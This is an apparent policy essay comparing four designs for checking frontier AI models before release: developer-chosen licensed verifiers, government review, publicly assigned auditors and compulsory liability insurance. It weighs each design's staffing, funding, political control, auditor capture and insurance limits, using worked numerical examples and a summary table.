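Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and a way to pace the whole frontier. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and the authorities could block training as well as deployment under certain conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*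 (2026). Power over training matters because a review before release comes too late to prevent some harms, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the outline but asks who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and whether it is good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it, and he worries that companies could satisfy the law with paperwork. A government with the power to block a model also needs people who can judge when to block one.

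The best evidence for direct government review comes from other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checks were expensive, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. They were heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Private parties did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there was far too much for a government to check by itself.

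For AI, the paper recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings. A private market under public supervision could handle most audits of governance and security, along with tests that only need a user's access. The researchers studied how governments have divided this work, but did not measure whether the regimes prevented accidents. Heavy public involvement can still go wrong, as the FAA's closeness to the airlines it inspected shows.

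### Staff, money and political control

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a market the size of the US, based on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They also thought that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Gottheimer's bill names four threats, so if each needed its own team of 12, a review would occupy 48 people for 30 days. If five developers each submitted six models a year, reviews would keep about 120 people busy on average, and many more whenever several companies released models in the same month.

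CAISI, the US government centre that already tests models, has a budget of $15 million, according to the think tank Third Way. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including equipment, the budget would pay for 60 people. The NSA has far more money and its staff already hold clearances, which is a good argument for giving it the job. But it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

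Congress has not yet shown that it would pay for more capacity. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision. It creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, authorises no money for the office and gives it only limited power to charge fees.

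This weakness affects licensed choice at least as much as government review. An official with no staff cannot catch a lenient verifier, so the threat of losing a licence would deter very little. An agency supervising private verifiers could also fail for years without anyone noticing, whereas an agency that falls behind on its own reviews has a visible queue.

Gottheimer's bill limits waiting times by allowing deployment if the government does not finish its review in time. Brookings similarly suggests a licence, based on audits by approved agencies, that takes effect automatically after a set period, as in American merger control. Developers of English tower blocks, who have waited months beyond the legal limit, might welcome such a rule. But if 60 days is too short for an overworked agency to understand a model, the model can be deployed without a proper review, and a developer can improve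 its chances by submitting more documents than the reviewers have time to read.

In support of private verifiers, the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. The lack of tests is a reason to pay many groups to invent them, but it doesn't settle who should run them, since a government could buy a good test from a private laboratory and run it itself.

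A government reviewer doesn't depend on developers for business, but it does answer to political leaders. Third Way complains that the White House already decides case by case which models companies may release, through executive orders and export controls. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) mentions that the White House used export controls in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cited the Fable restrictions as a reason to set up a transparent and legally sound process instead.

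A statute would help, but an official whom politicians can dismiss may still go easy on a favoured company or hard on a disliked one. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint its under secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. An article in Tech Policy Press also expressed doubt that a federal review staffed by the intelligence services and influenced by big technology companies would be any better than relying on the companies' executives.

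One way to protect a reviewer's budget from politicians is to have the industry pay. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body funded mostly by AI companies. The companies would at first share models with it up to 30 days before release, and passing its assessment could later become compulsory. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerages. FINRA collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from its member firms in 2024, according to Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*.

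A developer could not switch to a rival of such a body, but the body would depend on very few developers for its fees, and they could press together for a smaller budget or an easier test. Hassabis proposes consulting the companies on the early tests, to be followed eventually by independent ones. Tech Trenches also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that only 18 investment bankers were sanctioned, none for advising on a public merger. The low count might mean that bankers behaved well or that the SEC handled the serious cases, but Tuch called the system a failure.

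### Assigning auditors to AI developers

A public body could instead assign private auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Every large developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on AI. The fund would pay a fixed fee for each audit, high enough to cover the work, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. The developer could object to an auditor with a proven conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement.

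Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Gottheimer's bill would do this. Stein and colleagues came close in 2024, when they named publicly appointed specialists, alongside public bodies, as suitable auditors for the most critical tests. They suggested keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that officials could appoint them quickly. They reasoned that auditors chosen by their clients have to be lenient to be chosen again, whereas those chosen by the public have to be good.

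In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they check. But the state could later use a registry of qualified evaluators to assign them to companies.

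Fathom, which promotes IVOs, leaves open in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* whether there should be a competitive market of IVOs or a single one, which would leave developers no choice. It says a competitive market suits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification, which Fathom wants for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would do compulsory verification.

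The main difficulty is that there are so few auditors. Suppose six are qualified, two have other business with a certain developer, and a rotation rule excludes the one that has just finished there. Only three remain in the draw, and the developer can get on good terms with all of them beforehand by offering consulting work, jobs or free use of its models. In the earlier example, an auditor with 40 of other business and a one-in-ten chance of exposure expects to lose 4 by giving a false approval, so a favour worth 5 could tempt it. Random assignment therefore also needs a ban on such favours.

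Repeat checks would make favours riskier for auditors. If they raised the chance of exposure to three in ten, the same auditor would expect to lose 12. But five developers with two reports a year produce only ten reports, so rechecking a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, would mean two rechecks a year, or one per developer about every two and a half years. The public body could pay to recheck far more than a fifth, though a thorough audit takes months and the second team would come from the same small pool.

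A recheck of an AI model is also harder to interpret than a second sample from a pipe. The developer would have to preserve the exact version the first team tested and the records of the tests. Even then, two honest teams could disagree about how to score the results, a problem METR encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol. The public body would have to set the scoring rules in advance, or it would punish auditors for differences of opinion.

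Each recheck and rotation also lets more people see the developer's secrets. Auditors who move between rival companies might take useful knowledge with them, and a stolen model could be dangerous in itself. Longer assignments, security clearances and work on the developer's premises would reduce these risks, though clearances also shrink the pool of auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. A fund that guaranteed several years of work might attract new auditors, which would help any design that relies on private auditors.

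A developer that cannot dismiss its auditor also needs some protection from a slow or careless one. To address possible queues for licensed verifiers, the opinion newsletter Amuse on X proposes requiring written reasons for every refusal and giving developers the right to take valid evidence from one verifier to another. The same rules would suit assigned auditors. If a public body could hand a half-finished audit to a new team, it could remove a bad auditor without making the developer start again.

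### Making insurers judge the risk

An insurer that approves a dangerous company has to pay the claims, while an auditor that makes the same mistake pays only a small part of the damage, if any. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined $745,000.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* bases its argument on this difference. It proposes replacing IVOs that developers choose and pay with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. An insurer would charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it, and could inspect it during the year. Nestlé had a similar reason to send its own inspectors to the peanut plant in Georgia.

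Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that it tends to help where firms already had too little reason to take care. A start-up racing its rivals, for example, can't lose more than it owns, so it has no reason to fear damages beyond that, whereas an insurer must hold capital against them.

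Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. Trout also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with part of a 50% fall in American workplace injuries between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working practices were also changing, so it is unclear how much insurers contributed. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he finished the research before joining it.

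Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses it to argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes paid for lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Insurers pay for legal liability, which they can reduce in this way without reducing the harm.

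The more harm the law excuses, the less an insurer has to pay and the less reason it has to inspect AI developers. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new regulations. Ball's plan would instead protect certified developers from some lawsuits.

### Shopping for an insurer

Developers can shop for insurers too. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, and a developer's yearly chance of causing one is 1% if it is careful and 2% if it is careless. Being careful costs 8 a year. The developer expects a disaster to bankrupt it, so it compares only its yearly costs. Insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge just enough to cover the claims they expect to pay.

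| Insurer | Premium if careful | Premium if careless | Careful developer's total cost | Careless developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 20 |
| Can pay only 300 | 3 | 6 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 6 |

With the strong insurer, taking care costs the developer less than being careless. But being careless with the weak insurer costs it even less, 6 instead of 18, and leaves victims with 700 of unpaid losses. The weak insurer is cheap because it cannot pay in full, not because it has misjudged the risk or is hiding something. An insurer that is too optimistic would also win customers, and a clean record for a few years would not reveal its mistake.

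A law could require the insurer to hold enough capital to pay the whole sum. It would also have to bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already use such subsidiaries, known as captives, and Trout says these aren't independent enough to be a real check.

### Losses too large to insure

Developers may not be able to buy enough insurance at any price. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's cover is limited to roughly $300 million. The FRONTIER Act's damage threshold for a catastrophe is more than three times that, and the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, the government would have to stop the developers or relax the rule.

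Insurers have meanwhile been withdrawing cover for AI. In 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Specialist insurers offer cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, and another insurer cited the technology's "black box" nature, Tech Policy Press reported.

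CSIS points to two deeper problems. A fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, so an insurer could not count on premiums from unaffected customers to cover them. Insurers also cannot see whether a company's safety controls exist. Fortune (2026) published a related complaint that outsiders cannot independently distinguish an AI company with excellent safety from a mediocre one. Insurers that can't tell the two apart have to charge them the same premium, so the safer company gets no discount. CSIS therefore wants governments to license IVOs, partly for insurers' benefit. An insurer that hired the IVO itself would have good reason to want a strict one.

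AI companies could pool their risks in a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators use a mutual for some risks and a joint pool of commercial insurers for others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a plan to make frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophes, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Suppose five members share losses equally, and one becomes careless and adds 10 to the expected losses. The other four bear 8 of that and will want the careless member to stop. But that member bears only 2, so the mutual must also charge it more or inspect it closely, and five close rivals may find it hard to agree on either.

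Outside investors could supply more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators might require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but they would lose the money if a defined disaster happened. Because the money is already set aside, the payout would not depend on an insurer staying solvent. Investors would still need someone to estimate the odds, and if the developer chose and paid that person, it could shop for a favourable estimate, as bond issuers did for ratings.

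The state could also take on losses that are too large for private insurers. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory scheme in which the government would cover these losses and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Setting the fee would require much the same expertise as reviewing the models, so the government would again be short of qualified staff. Trout notes that governments could not pay for the very worst outcomes either. Insurance cannot compensate victims if a disaster leaves nobody to claim, so the only useful power over those risks is the power to stop the model.

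### The four designs compared

These designs can be combined. A government could test for the worst dangers itself, assign auditors to check whether companies keep their promises, and require insurance for losses that insurers can afford. The table shows each design separately.

| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who loses money on a false approval | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
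| Licensed choice, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The verifier, if the government finds out and revokes its licence | Developers shop for leniency |
| Government review | The law | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | Nobody at the agency, though officials may lose their jobs | Too few experts, automatic approval after a deadline, and political pressure |
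| Assigned auditors | A public body, by draw or appointment | A common fund | The auditor, if a repeat check exposes it and the public body drops it | A small pool that developers can court, and more people with access to secrets |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses the insurer, which decides how to inspect | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, up to its policy limit or its capital | Losses larger than the insurer can pay, or no cover for sale |
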